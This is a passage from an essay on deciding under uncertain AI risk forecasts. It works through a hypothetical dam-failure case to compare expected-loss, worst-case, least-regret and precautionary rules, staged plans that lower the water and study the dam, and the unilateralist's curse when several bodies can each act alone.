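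Higher stakes can change a decision even when the best estimate stays the same. Suppose the forecast were 1%, with a medium-confidence range of 0.6–1.6% and a high-confidence range of 0.3–3%. Under the worst-case rule, a town would leave the reservoir full if it required medium confidence, but drain it if it required high confidence.

A critic could object that this counts the stakes twice, since the 50-unit loss from a failure already determines the 2% threshold. One reasonable reply is that the threshold reflects how bad a failure would be, while the width of the range reflects how much the town trusts the forecast. The required level of confidence still depends on attitude, however, so the council should set it before seeing the forecast.

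The approach helps less when the evidence is very poor. If all the models could share a serious fault, even their widest range deserves only low confidence. Someone who demands high confidence must then use an even wider range, in the extreme case 0% to 100%. With that range, the worst-case rule would require owners to drain every dam about which little is known. If 1% of a country's 1,000 dams were going to fail, draining all 1,000 would cost 1,000 units to prevent losses of 500.

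### When both options can kill

The weak form of the precautionary principle, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The town can accept that and still not know whether draining the reservoir is cost-effective. Strong versions, such as the 1998 Wingspread Statement, place the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the dangerous activity. Under these versions, the town would have to drain the reservoir because the dam's owner cannot prove that the dam is safe, and it would not need any probabilities to decide.

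Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle gives no direction, because every option, including inaction, carries risks. Banning nuclear power can increase the use of coal, which contributes to global warming. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but denies them drugs that would have saved their lives. Sunstein argues that people overlook this partly because they focus on the danger at hand and neglect the effects of the remedy.

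The dam has the same problem if the town needs the water. Suppose draining the reservoir creates a 3% chance of a lethal drought within ten years, which would also be a loss of 50 units. Nobody can prove the town would be safe without the reservoir, so the strong principle forbids both draining it and leaving it full.

Comparing expected losses still suggests that the town should leave the reservoir full. Draining now has an expected loss of 2.5 units (1 + 3% × 50), while leaving the reservoir full at a 4% risk of failure has an expected loss of 2 (4% × 50). The drought has raised the action threshold from 2% to 5%. But this conclusion depends on a drought forecast that may be as hard to verify as the forecast for the dam.

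Ranges do not solve this problem. If the chance of a drought could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, the worst expected loss from draining is 1 + 5% × 50, or 3.5 units. Leaving the reservoir full at a 7% risk of failure has the same expected loss, so the worst-case rule produces a tie. The largest regret is 3 units for draining and 2 units for leaving the reservoir full, which reverses the earlier result.

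Defenders of precaution have proposed several ways to avoid the paralysis, most of which Steel finds inadequate in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. One is to apply the principle only to dangers supported by a minimum amount of evidence, but the drought and the dam failure might both meet that standard. Another is to consider only the danger at issue, which means ignoring the drought. Steel thinks the answer is proportionality, or fitting the precaution to the size of the risk, but concedes that earlier accounts left the idea too vague to resolve such conflicts.

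The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit the worst-case approach to cases that meet four conditions: nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution costs very little, it is sure to prevent the catastrophe, and every alternative might lead to catastrophe. Draining the reservoir costs too much to qualify. Steel adds that when all four conditions hold, the choice is easy and many other rules would give the same answer.

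*Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* sets out a newer version that avoids paralysis by giving absolute priority to reducing the chance of catastrophe. Other costs and benefits matter only when two options carry the same chance. Under this rule, the town should drain the reservoir, because the 3% chance of a drought is lower than the 4% chance of catastrophe if the reservoir stays full, even though draining has the higher expected loss. If the chance of a drought were 4.1%, the town should leave the reservoir full. The rule gives a clear answer, but that answer depends on a difference between two forecasts that nobody can verify.

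The rule also needs a boundary between catastrophes and ordinary losses. Stefánsson (2024) shows in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that one more death can change what the rule permits. If a catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, a drought that would kill 99 at worst does not count as one. If the drought might kill 100, the only benefit that could justify draining is a lower chance of catastrophe. A vague boundary can lead to choices that go round in a circle, or leave no permissible choice. Stefánsson accepts that the rule may still work well in practice when people cannot estimate probabilities precisely.

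Most defenders of the precautionary principle allow some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits, as *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes. Philosophers still dispute whether the principle can be a coherent decision rule, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) argues in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* that the critics have not proved their case. Even if the principle is coherent, a town facing both a flood and a drought still has to find a way to compare the two dangers.

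A modest form of precaution works like insurance. Sunstein points out that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble has a slightly lower expected loss. A town with the same attitude might drain at a 1.98% risk of failure instead of waiting for 2%. This attitude makes sense when only one option is dangerous, but it does not help the town decide which of two disasters to insure against.

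### Lowering the water first

The town can keep the reservoir partly full. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* recommends that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to stay flexible while new information comes in.

Suppose lowering the water by a few metres halves the risk of failure and costs 0.05 units a year in lost water and power, with no danger of drought. Suppose also that the study always finds the right answer. The table compares five plans under two possible ten-year risks of failure with a full reservoir, 1% and 7%. The average treats the two risks as equally likely.

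| Plan | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 7% | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the reservoir full | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Drain now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lower the water for ten years | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Study for a year, then decide | 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Lower the water, study for a year, then decide | 0.53 | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

Lowering the water and studying the dam has the best average result and the smallest regret, as it is never more than 0.23 units worse than the best choice in hindsight. Planners call such a plan robust because it does tolerably well whichever forecast is right. Lowering the water for ten years without a study is much less robust. Most of the benefit comes from learning the risk and acting on it. The lower water makes it less dangerous to wait for the study, and extends how long the study is worth waiting for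 from about 17 months to two years.

Under the worst-case rule, the town should still drain now, because draining never loses more than 1 unit. The staged plan beats draining only if the study is right at least 91% of the time. A plan that is robust from 1% to 7% may also do badly outside that range. For example, at a 20% risk, a year of study with the water lowered would have an expected loss of 1.55 units.

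The town should set the triggers for its staged plan in advance. For example, it could commit to draining the reservoir if seepage rises by a quarter or if the study puts the remaining risk above 2%. Engineers have to set these levels low enough to leave time to drain the reservoir through its gates. If that takes two months, a warning sign that appears a week before a collapse comes too late to serve as a trigger. They also have to check that the partial measure is safe, because lowering the water too quickly can make the upstream face of an earth dam slide.

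The plan also needs a final date, after which the town drains the reservoir unless the study has shown that the dam is safe. Without one, the study could run late and the engineers could keep asking for another three months. Each extension is short enough to be worth waiting for, so a town that judges each request separately could wait for years.

Sunstein similarly suggests that regulators could match their response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. For the dam, one news story about seepage might justify an inspection, and measurements confirming it might justify lowering the water. An AI forecast can start this process even when the evidence for it is far too weak to justify the final step.

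Some decisions cannot be carried out in stages. A government cannot safely test a war plan with a small attack, because the other side may respond with full-scale war. An institution should therefore ask whether a small first step can be reversed before treating it as a test.

### When anyone can act alone

So far, only the town has decided whether to drain the reservoir. Suppose instead that five bodies can each open the gates: the operator, the regulator, the regional government, the army and a power company. Each buys its own AI forecast and will drain the reservoir if the forecast is 4%. As before, each forecaster has a 20% chance of giving 4% when the true risk is 1%. If the forecasters' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one body drains the reservoir by mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

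Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even if all the agents are well informed and want the common good, because whoever most overestimates the value of acting decides for all. In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action would do harm equal to one standard deviation of that error, a single agent has a 16% chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

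One of their hypothetical cases has twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, and one goes ahead. If each country had its own AI forecaster, the country with the most alarming forecast of warming, or the most reassuring forecast of side effects, would be the most likely to act.

The agents can reduce the danger by sharing their evidence before deciding. If they cannot communicate, each can consider what it should conclude if its forecast were the most extreme, and require a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two agents and one standard deviation above zero for four.

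Bostrom and colleagues also consider a majority vote. If at least three of the five bodies must favour draining, the chance of draining by mistake falls from 67% to 6%. When the true risk is 4% and each forecaster has an 80% chance of estimating it correctly, the majority reaches the right decision 94% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be much worse in that case, because at least one body would block the draining 67% of the time. An institution should therefore be as careful about giving out vetoes as about giving out the power to act.

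If all five bodies use the same AI system, a vote makes no difference, because they will all be wrong together 20% of the time.

One objection is that people who act alone are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most others with access probably opposed leaking them. They concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, takes up their concession.

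In the dam case, the right response to one body's disagreement depends on why it disagrees. If the operator alone wants to drain because it has seen alarming seepage measurements, outvoting it would be a mistake, and the other four bodies should see the measurements before they vote. If the operator has the same evidence as everyone else but received a higher forecast, it has little reason to act alone.

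### Which rule fits which case

The choice of rule depends on whether the town has time to learn more, whether the harm from waiting can be reversed, and how good the town's range of probabilities is.

| Rule | Time to learn | Reversibility of waiting | Quality of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow for an unsound analysis | Not needed | Works either way | Needs one forecast and rough estimates of how it could be wrong |
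| Wait for more information | Essential, and the study must be quick and accurate | Best if waiting does no permanent harm | Needs probabilities for the figures in the range |
| Worst-case rule | Not needed | Favours acting if only waiting can cause disaster | Depends on the worst figure for each option, so weak evidence there can decide the matter |
| Least regret | Not needed | Works either way, but only if all the harms are counted | Needs good evidence for both ends |
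| Match the range to the stakes | Useful for narrowing a range that straddles the threshold | Works either way, but the range must cover the dangers of acting too | Needs several ranges, ranked by how well evidence supports them |
| Strong precaution | Not needed | Gives no direction if both acting and waiting can do permanent harm | Needs only credible evidence of danger |
| Lower the water and study | Essential, but allows a longer study | Useful if a partial step makes waiting safer | Can be wide, but must include the true risk |
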